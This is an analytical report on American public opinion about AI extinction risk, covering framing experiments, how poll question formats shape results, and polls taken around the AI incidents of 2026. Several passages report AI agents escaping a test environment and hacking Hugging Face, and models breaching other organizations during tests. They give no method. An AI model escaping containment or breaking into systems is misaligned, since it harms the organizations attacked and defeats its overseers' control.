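The experiments count against one version of the finite pool of worry, which would predict that people rate present harms lower after reading about extinction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines reduced the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a result on the edge of significance after correction. But in the third, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered minutes after reading, so the experiments can't rule out competition between worries over months. *Anthropomorphism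 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that extinction warnings could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, whether or not they change how individual readers think.

### Faces, analogies and a real incident

If extinction is too abstract, writers can try to make it vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes an experiment on this that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The researchers had 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia each read one short story about a danger from AI, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, while others gave statistics about many victims.

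All the stories raised concern. Those with a single victim raised it more, by a tiny but statistically significant amount (a coefficient of 0.06). Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and the researchers attributed nearly all of the extra concern to vividness. But they had randomized the victim, not the vividness, so something else, such as sympathy for the victim, may have both raised concern and made the stories seem more vivid.

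The most compelling story was a hypothetical one, set in the future, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. The others came from news reports. A future harm can evidently be as compelling as present ones when it happens to one person whom readers can imagine. Extinction is harder to convey through one person's story, though *The Day After* suggests it's possible.

An analogy may have some of the same effect. In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence that used Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to hire adults to run it. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed, and asking whether they have become more concerned encourages them to say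 yes.

A real incident may be more persuasive than either. In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative and liberal focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and the catastrophic risks described next no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

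They also began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such comparisons would make people take the danger less seriously, but these participants seem to have taken it more seriously. Engagious gives no sample sizes, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so this is only a promising idea for an experiment. If it holds up, an incident would help by making catastrophe seem possible rather than near.

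### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard the message that Trippenbach and colleagues singled out as likely to fail. Nate Soares, the institute president who doesn't save for retirement, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 attendees thought before and afterwards.

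Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median can jump by 20 points when only a few people with answers near it move up one range. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one.

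The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. One would expect the opposite if a blunt message about death made newcomers defensive.

But people who can't bear to think about extinction are unlikely to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. Those who came were already unusually worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. The event can therefore show that some people listen to an extinction message for an hour without recoiling, but not how common they are.

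Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. Although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have given a higher number because they knew what the speaker hoped they would say. Forty people answered only the first survey. If they were less convinced than the 89 who answered both, the results overstate how persuasive the talk was. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. A fairer test would invite people at random from a general list, pay them to come, and send half of them to a lecture on something else. Surveying both groups again a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

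### Separating the date from the story

The Harvard survey set no time limit on extinction, so an attendee who moved from 50% to 70% may have been thinking of 2030 or of the next century. In the other tests, researchers changed the subject of a message, the victim in a story or the evidence for a danger. These changes mostly affect vividness and personal relevance, and sometimes raise concern or willingness to act. None of these researchers tested the same catastrophe with an earlier and a later year, as Menon and Zhang did for unemployment.

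*AI 2027* would be good material for such an experiment because it combines all three ingredients. Researchers could write a short version and a copy with every date 30 years later. They could tell each as a story or as a dry summary, and set each among officials or in an ordinary family, which makes eight versions. With 2,440 participants, as many as Menon and Zhang had, each version would have 305 readers.

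The comparison between early and late dates would still use everyone, with 1,220 people in each group, and would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations on worry. Testing whether an early date matters more when the story is about a family would be harder. The same 80% chance would require the date's effects in the two settings to differ by about 0.23 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.11 would take roughly four times as many people. The researchers should also ask readers how credible the date seemed and how near the catastrophe felt, so that a null result would be easier to interpret than Menon and Zhang's.

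## Why many call AI an extinction risk and few call it the top problem

In a survey of 2,545 US adults, 33% saw a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, and most of that group have probably never heard of *AI 2027*. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos ran the survey from 9 to 13 October 2026, and The Pulse of NH carries ABC's release as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

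Yet hardly anyone mentions AI in Gallup's monthly telephone poll, which asks a random sample of adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The closest one to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Of the 1,200 people Gallup (2026) interviewed in July 2026, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in that category. The figure was 1% in both August and September. In September, 30% of answers concerned the government or poor leadership, and 13% concerned the cost of living.

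The small rise in August means little. In a sample of 1,200, anything under 0.5% is fewer than six people, so one more person can raise the published figure to 1%. Gallup had also recorded 1% in December 2025, and the category has not gone above that since.

Most of the gap between 33% and 1% exists because respondents had different tasks in the two polls, so the figures don't show that a third of the country expects extinction and doesn't care.

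### Rating a problem and naming one

Some polls have people rate each issue separately, so they can call AI very important without choosing it over the economy. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the November congressional elections. The economy came first, with 84% calling it very important. AI came 11th with 44%, slightly ahead of the size of the federal government (43%) and environment and climate policy (41%).

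AI ranks lower as a concern when people must choose between issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine *The Argument*, reports that only 6% of registered voters surveyed put AI among their two top issues, though 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. An April 2026 ranking described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* placed AI 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance to voters had risen more than that of any other issue.

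The extinction figures also depend on the answers offered. In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled Americans for Politico about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could accurately report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear the end of humanity, depending on which answers are counted.

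| What people did | Who answered, and when | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the risk that AI destroys humanity (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher |
| Rated the importance of 16 issues to their vote (Pew Research Center) | Registered voters, published October 2026 | 44% "very important" |
| Rated the risk of human extinction from AI (The Pulse of NH) | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026 | 33% "high risk" |
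| Gave their two top issues (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 6% |
| Named the most important problem in their own words (Gallup) | Adults, September 2026 | 1% |

As with AI, far fewer people name a familiar problem in answer to an open question than call it a big problem when asked to rate it. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports how many adults called various issues "a very big problem for the country" in April 2026. The 13 problems it tracks over time don't include AI, but several roughly match Gallup's categories for the same month.

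| Problem, April 2026 | "Very big problem" (Pew Research Center) | Named as most important (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of healthcare | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | under 0.5% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

More than half of Americans thought drug addiction was a very big problem, but almost none named it as the top problem. That gap is wider than the one for AI. It arises because many people think addiction is serious but very few think it is the most serious problem, not because addiction seems far off.

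Only unemployment had a lower rating than immigration among the seven problems in the table, yet immigration tied with inflation in the open question. The 38% who called illegal immigration a very big problem must have included many people who cared about immigration more than anything else. AI has no large group like that. Question format explains how a share can fall from a third of the public to a few per cent, but it doesn't explain why so few people put AI first.

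The same change happens when one company asks both kinds of question. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that in October 2026, 29% of registered voters told Gallup that climate change was extremely important to their vote, the lowest score of 11 topics. When Gallup asked its open question a month earlier, 1% of adults named the environment, pollution or climate change.

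Poll answers depend on how many issues people can name, as well as on whether they see a list that jogs their memory. AP's *Estas son las prioridades de los estadounidenses para el gobierno en 2026* reports an open question from December 2025 that let people name up to five issues for the government to work on in the coming year. About four in ten mentioned healthcare. In January, 5% named it in Gallup's open question. Wanting the government to work on an issue isn't quite the same as thinking it the country's most important problem, but that difference seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

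### One hundred respondents

Gallup lets people mention more than one problem, but most don't. From January to September 2026, the answers added up to 133% to 140%, so people named about 1.3 or 1.4 problems on average.

Suppose Gallup interviews 100 people, and 33 of them see a high risk of human extinction from AI. Each of the 33 privately ranks the country's problems by importance. AI comes first for one person, second for another, third for four, fourth for six and fifth for seven. The other 14 rank it lower. None of the remaining 67 people in the sample would mention AI.

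If 67 people name one problem and 33 name two, the person who puts AI first will certainly mention it. The person who puts it second has a one-in-three chance of getting that far. The expected number of mentions is therefore

1 + (0.33 × 1) = 1.33,

which Gallup would normally publish as 1%. If everyone named exactly two problems, two people would mention AI. If everyone named five, 19 would. All 33 have the same opinion of AI throughout, and the published figure varies from 1% to 19% only because of how many problems they mention.

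### Fears of AI in other categories

Gallup's table has no category for AI alone, so some answers about AI probably end up in other categories. Gallup might count "AI is going to take everyone's job" under unemployment, and "Congress is letting technology companies do what they like" under poor leadership. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

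But those categories are too small to contain many answers about AI. In September 2026, unemployment and jobs stood at 1%, and "other non-economic" problems at 5%. Even if all those answers were about AI, adding them to the technology category would bring it to only 7%.

The category for government and poor leadership, at 30%, is large enough to contain many more. But it stood at 32% in January, before most of the year's warnings and incidents. If people had begun to express a growing fear of AI as anger at their leaders, one might expect the category to have grown, unless other complaints about the government became rarer at the same time.

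### The people who believe it and rank something else higher

The ABC and Gallup polls had different respondents, so they cannot show whether people who fear extinction are more likely than others to make AI a priority. Jain asked the same voters both questions and reports that 25% of them thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

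| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other voters | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). If the two views were unrelated, we would expect 1.6% of voters (27% × 6%) to hold both. In the survey, about 2% did.

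These percentages are rounded, so the true figure for this small cell could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Jain's figures therefore cannot show whether believers rank AI a little higher than others do. But even if the figure were 3%, only about one believer in nine would have made AI a top issue, and half of the voters who made it a top issue would not have thought extinction likely. Those voters may have been thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's homework.

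The survey shows that these voters cared more about two other things. It doesn't support the claim in the headline of Jain's article that they "don't care", and none of the results Jain gives are about worry.

### A yes without a date

The published results from ABC and Politico include no date for the end of humanity, so someone who has never thought about when it might happen can give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2030. We therefore can't treat the 33% as people who have short timelines and have failed to act on them.

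Among respondents to the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues who expected superintelligence beyond human control at some point, fewer than three in ten expected it within ten years. Losing control of a machine isn't the same as extinction, and Swedes may differ from Americans. But if American answers follow a similar pattern, most of the people who tell ABC that extinction is a high risk may not expect it in the next decade.

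A survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) came closer to testing whether short timelines increase concern. In April 2023, it asked 2,444 US adults about the risk of extinction from AI within ten years and within 50, and how worried they were about AI's negative effects. These answers let researchers compare people who see a serious risk within ten years with people who see one only over 50 years. If the first group is no more worried than the second, an early date adds little to concern.

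Even this comparison would leave some doubt, because people who see a serious risk within ten years probably also think extinction more likely overall, and may know more about AI or be more anxious in general. Researchers would have to compare people who give extinction the same overall probability but different dates, and ask them how near extinction feels.

### Does AI rank low because extinction feels distant?

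Jain thinks few voters call AI the top problem because it feels distant, in a broad sense. In a conversation about the survey with their editor, Jerusalem Demsas, he and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain also compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that voters disliked the idea, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

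Both examples suggest that people respond more strongly when a danger becomes real, but neither is about dates. Before the court overturned *Roe*, a voter might have doubted that it ever would, so the decision changed the likelihood of the danger. The industries also differ in how familiar people are with automation there and how much they expect from it.

Distance in time is probably not the main reason AI ranks low, because its nearer dangers haven't raised its rank. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of mass job losses, both of which seem plausible in October 2026. Anyone worried about these dangers could have named AI to Gallup, but the technology category, which presumably would have included such answers, still stood at 1% in September. Climate change also stood at 1%, though most people think it has already begun.

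So AI's low rank can be explained without assuming that its dangers feel far off, though that feeling may still contribute. People who believe AI could cause extinction may give it little thought because it seems remote, while hacking and unemployment may fall short of the top because prices and politicians bother people more.

### High risk, low probability

People may also rank AI low because they think extinction is improbable, even though they call the risk high. Most of us would call a flight with a 5% chance of crashing high-risk and still expect the plane to land. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could likewise call the risk high but worry more about rent, which is certain to come due.

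People rarely rank a country's problems by multiplying deaths by probabilities, and Gallup doesn't ask them to. If she ranked them that way, she would have to put AI above rents. A 5 per cent chance of killing about 340 million Americans amounts to 17 million expected deaths, and no plausible rise in rents would do as much harm.

This explanation works less well for people who say extinction is probable. Jain's 27% called extinction likely, but at most about one in nine of them made AI a top issue. Politico's 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If they meant it, low probability can't be the reason so few Americans name AI as the top problem.

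### Do people mean it?

Perhaps many respondents who told pollsters that AI would wipe out humanity didn't believe it, since their answer had no consequences for them. Seventeen per cent of American adults is more than 40 million people. If all of them were almost certain that AI would kill them before they retired, they would have good reason to stop paying into their pensions, and pension companies would presumably have noticed. They could be sincere and still keep saving if they expect the disaster after 2100, which is another reason for polls to ask for a date.

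The ABC results suggest that some answers express a general feeling about AI. About as many people saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%) as saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction (33%). Only 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive. These forecasts are odd if taken literally, since AI already helps with everyday tasks such as writing emails, while extinction remains hypothetical. They make more sense if respondents who dislike AI tend to choose the gloomier answer. According to The Pulse of NH, 57% of respondents thought AI was bad for society.

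But fewer than half as many respondents saw a high risk of extinction as saw a high risk of hacking, so a large share must have told the two apart rather than choosing the worst answer every time. People can also sincerely believe something without doing much about it. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who choose "high risk" for a percentage and then for a date. Those who had answered on impulse would probably give a much lower percentage than "high risk" suggests, or none.

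### What can anyone do about it?

People may also leave AI out when naming the top problem because they feel they can't influence it. The ABC poll offers some support for this, since 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to base their vote on it.

Americans who feel personally powerless may still believe that the government could act. In the same poll, two-thirds of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development because of the risks, and 31% wanted it to continue.

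Pessimism about the government doesn't keep other issues off the list either. In the AP survey of December 2025, about 66% of adults had little or no confidence the government could make progress on important national problems in 2026. Four in ten still asked it to work on healthcare. Gallup's largest category is the government itself, so people evidently name problems they don't expect the government to solve.

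A sense of control could matter more for extinction than for healthcare. Patients, doctors and local politicians can each improve healthcare a little, but a delivery driver has no obvious way to influence an AI laboratory in San Francisco. An experiment could test this by giving half the participants a realistic way to reduce the risk from AI before asking everyone to rank it against other problems. If control matters, that half should rank AI higher, even if they think extinction is no more likely than the others do.

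### Prices, politics and the limits of worry

Voters also had other pressing concerns in 2026. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities* describes an October AP-NORC poll in which 80% of registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living a top priority, and 68% said the same about ending the war with Iran. Petrol, whose price drivers see several times a week, cost $4.28 a gallon, about $1.27 more than a year earlier.

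When a question allows only one or two answers, people who name these issues have little or no room left to name AI. If people can worry about only so much at once, worry about petrol and the war should also make them less worried about AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test the hypothesis on climate change, because a frightening new hazard arrived everywhere within weeks. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, a few months after the first lockdown began. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had declined, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

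That is better evidence than two polls of different people, because Evensen and colleagues could see whether individuals had changed. But it comes only from Britain, and from an issue on which many people there had formed firm opinions years earlier. Concern about AI is newer and might weaken more easily.

Sisco and colleagues tested worry and attention separately, and got different results. On Twitter, people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to the pandemic. In surveys, worry about climate change did not fall as worry about COVID-19 rose, and people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. A new danger seems to draw attention away from an old one without making people less worried about it.

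Gallup's annual questions about worry also give little support to the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among their problems. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* reports that average worry across 16 issues was lower in March 2026 than a year before, although the Iran war was intensifying. The war might have drawn some worry away from these issues, most of which were domestic, but politics seems to have had a larger effect. According to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026), Republicans' average worry fell from 53% in Joe Biden's last year as president to 30%, while Democrats' stood at 51%, the same as in 2025.

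Republicans who stopped worrying about the listed issues probably worried less overall once their own party was in power, which left them with capacity to spare. If people always worried up to their limit, these Republicans would have had to find other things to worry about. Some may just have become less willing to tell a pollster that the country was in trouble under a president they supported. Either way, a low rank for AI doesn't show that Americans have no capacity left for worry.

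If the war ended and petrol became cheap again, AI could rise in Gallup's list because people had fewer urgent problems to mention, even if none of them had become more afraid of it. To find out whether fear had grown, pollsters would have to ask about it directly, in the same words as before.

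## Public opinion after the warnings and incidents of 2026

Between July and November 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of real organizations, AI companies suspended some of their work, and a famous scientist said that time to act had nearly run out. If short timelines or alarming events make people worry more about AI or rank it higher among issues, polls from these months should show it.

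### Four months of warnings

In mid-July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI soon concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and later explained this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three other organizations during badly configured tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported a further pause covering OpenAI's latest models.

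In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said there was "maybe a year" left to act. President Trump called such warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November.

Hinton's "maybe a year" is very short, but it is a deadline for action rather than a forecast of when the harm will come. The "12 years" of climate politics is a similar deadline.

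### Questions asked before and after

Few pollsters asked the same question about AI before and after the break-ins. Our World in Data says long-run, comparable data on American attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys cover a single moment.

When Reuters and Ipsos repeated a question about catastrophe in October 2026, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

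In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A second release with the same title put the figure at 53% in September, which the pollsters described as little changed. So people had already become more negative about AI before the break-ins, and their answers barely changed afterwards. But the question was about daily life, and someone can start to fear for humanity's future without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse.

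CBS News and YouGov also polled before and after the summer, but only the question about jobs clearly repeats. In May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that most people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported much the same concern. The September poll also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but there is no May result to compare it with.

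YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) did find a rise in concern. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This suggests that opinion did change. But "AI risks" includes lost jobs and faked videos as well as extinction, so concern about AI could have risen quickly while the answers to Reuters and Ipsos stayed the same.

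### Comparisons that don't work

Comparing questions from different pollsters can suggest opposite trends. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of voters polled in late February and early March were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were "very concerned". Comparing the Fox figure with the 73% would suggest that concern rose 21 points, while comparing it with the 38% would suggest that concern fell 14 points.

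Neither change is real. The Fox poll apparently gave voters no middle option, so those with moderate worries had to choose between "very" and "not very". Quinnipiac offered "somewhat" as an answer, and 35% chose it.

Polls about the speed of AI are also hard to compare. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that about six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In May, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought so about its development. In September, the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The pollsters worded their questions differently and recruited people in different ways, so the 64% is an estimate of opinion in September, not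 evidence of a trend or of the break-ins having reassured people.

"Too fast" can also mean several things. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. We can't tell from a single answer about speed which of the two was on his mind.

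### What a flat figure can hide

Two polls taken far apart may miss changes in opinion between them, even when their wording matches. In its yearly survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. From the first and last figures alone, opinion would seem not to have moved. The Reuters/Ipsos figure could likewise have fallen during the spring and recovered after July, or risen in September and fallen back by October.

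The Bentley figures also show how much opinion can change without a dramatic event. The share of people who saw more harm than good in AI had grown by eight points in a year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the figures in July, probably too early for the break-ins to have had much influence.

Fox's own polls also showed worry about AI rising before the summer. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. In March 2026, Fox News (2026) put the share who were extremely or very concerned at 66%, the same as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance or different wording. But if worry was already growing by 3.5 points a year, it would have risen about three points between December and October without any incident. A later poll would have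 to show a larger increase before anyone could attribute it to the break-ins.

The Fox polls also allow a loose comparison between expecting change soon and worrying about it. The share of voters who thought AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in early 2026. Worry rose over roughly the same period, as we would expect if change seems more frightening when it is close. But the change voters expected could have been welcome, and people who began using chatbots in those years may have become both more impressed by AI and more worried about it.

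A modest effect of the break-ins would also be hard to see. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 voters before an event and another 1,000 afterwards, and about 62% give the worried answer. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The two results must differ by more than four points to be statistically significant, and the true change must be about six points for the pollster to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

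News that many people missed is unlikely to shift the polls much. Most participants in Engagious' focus groups hadn't heard of the attack on Hugging Face. If three in ten voters heard about it, and a tenth of those changed their answer as a result, the national figure would move by three points, a change the polls probably wouldn't detect.

Opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans could also cancel out in the overall figures. In the Fox poll from early spring, 58% of Republicans were concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. By October, 40% of Democrats but 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll. On speed, Democrats and Republicans differed by nine points in YouGov's May poll (77% and 68%) and by about 25 points in the September AP-NORC poll.

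These comparisons use polls from different pollsters, so they have the same weakness as those above. A partisan split is plausible, because a Republican president was dismissing the warnings while Democrats campaigned against data centres. But CBS News found in mid-September that views of AI didn't closely follow party. If there was a split, some Democrats may have become more afraid and some Republicans less so, which could leave the national average unchanged.

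Demands on government may also have had little room to grow. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77% of voters already thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In September, about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

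### Did AI become a higher priority?

Belief that AI could endanger humanity might have stayed the same while AI rose on the list of national problems. Similarly, the climate marches could have made climate change a higher priority for the public without making people more concerned about it.

Echelon Insights' voter polls for the news company Puck provide a very good baseline for testing this. They ask voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16. In Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% chose AI as one of the two. The figure was the same in the June and July editions, and the July interviews took place on 9–13 July, just before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If 8% chose AI when asked the same question in October, that would be good evidence of a rise, though not of its cause.

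Gallup's open-ended question covers the summer, but the share of answers in its technology category barely changed. In an April ranking, AI had grown in importance more than any other issue. AI may well have become a higher priority during 2026, but the evidence for that predates the break-ins.

### What the exit poll measured

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes AI data centres as a major factor for more than half of voters.

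According to *2026 United States elections*, ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC, Fox and the Associated Press all relied on one survey that year, the Voter Poll by the research company SSRS. Because the networks used the same interviews, their results don't confirm each other. The survey combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before election day. CNN also used it in 2025, when Edwards-Levy (2025) explained in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that the first figures come out before the pollsters adjust them to match the election results. Small changes to the early figures would therefore be normal.

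The 4% in July and the 56% in November can't be compared directly because the questions were different. The exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial or major, and about 90% said so of corruption and 89% of the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, CBS News (2026) reports, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. AI and data centres were among many issues that concerned voters, well behind prices, and without a matching question from an earlier election we can't say whether they had become more important to voters.

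It isn't clear how many of the 56% were thinking about AI itself. CNN's version of the question combined AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. Under either wording, people who fear human extinction would give the same answer as people who fear higher electricity bills.

### Water, bills, jobs and campaigns

Data centres became unpopular quickly, mostly for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, while support fell from 33% to 27%. The share taking neither side fell from 25% to 10%, so on balance most of the new opponents previously had no firm view. They can't have been reacting mainly to the break-ins, which had only just become public.

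In August, a survey of 1,000 adults asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran it, gives the main reasons:

| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
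| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Fear of catastrophe could account for only part of the 13%, alongside general dislike of technology companies. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes similar local complaints about noise, property values, water and energy.

In another Fox poll, reported in September in *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks* (Balara, 2026), 71% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own area, but 52% favoured building them in remote places. The two shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of voters must have held both views. Fear of extinction can't explain that combination, because an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous if its data centre is remote. Concern about local effects, such as water use, could explain it.

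Nazzaro and Frazin call data centres one of the few tangible representations of AI. In terms of construal level theory, data centres make AI less distant in space. A woman who drives past a data centre construction site every morning may feel that AI has arrived in her life, but still think of an AI catastrophe as remote, or never think of one.

Worry about jobs is another rival cause. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's growing concern to fear that AI will take jobs. CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. In an early 2026 poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% named job loss as their biggest concern as AI improves, behind electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%).

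People fear hacking, so a reader could take the news that AI agents had broken into computer systems as a story about cybercrime. Even after a summer of news about agents acting on their own, 52% of people told Quinnipiac in September that they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

The campaigns may also have influenced opinion, since voters often care about what candidates talk about. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Democrats had united against data centres about a year before the election. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their winning campaigns. In October, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

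Talking Points Memo suggests that the issue of data centres helped Democrats. In its August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. The survey can't show whether the opposition or the candidate preference came first, because voters also adopt the opinions of candidates they already like. But local anger was certainly real, as voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and related construction, including a ban in Ohio.

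### Telling a date from an event

The short timeline and the visible events of 2026 reached the public within a few months of each other, so someone who was more worried in October than in June might have been reacting to Hinton's date, the break-ins, the pauses or a candidate's advertisement. None of the polls above included a question about when people expected AI to do serious harm, so we can't tell whether they came to expect it sooner. YouGov's two long-running surveys, tracked by Our World in Data, cover whether workers worry about automation and whether people think robots will *ever* surpass human intelligence.

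More frequent polls would help a little, because a rise in worry between the first disclosure in July and Amodei's essay in September could hardly be a response to the essay. But the Quinnipiac, CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos interviews that might have shown such a rise all took place after both the first break-ins and the essay.

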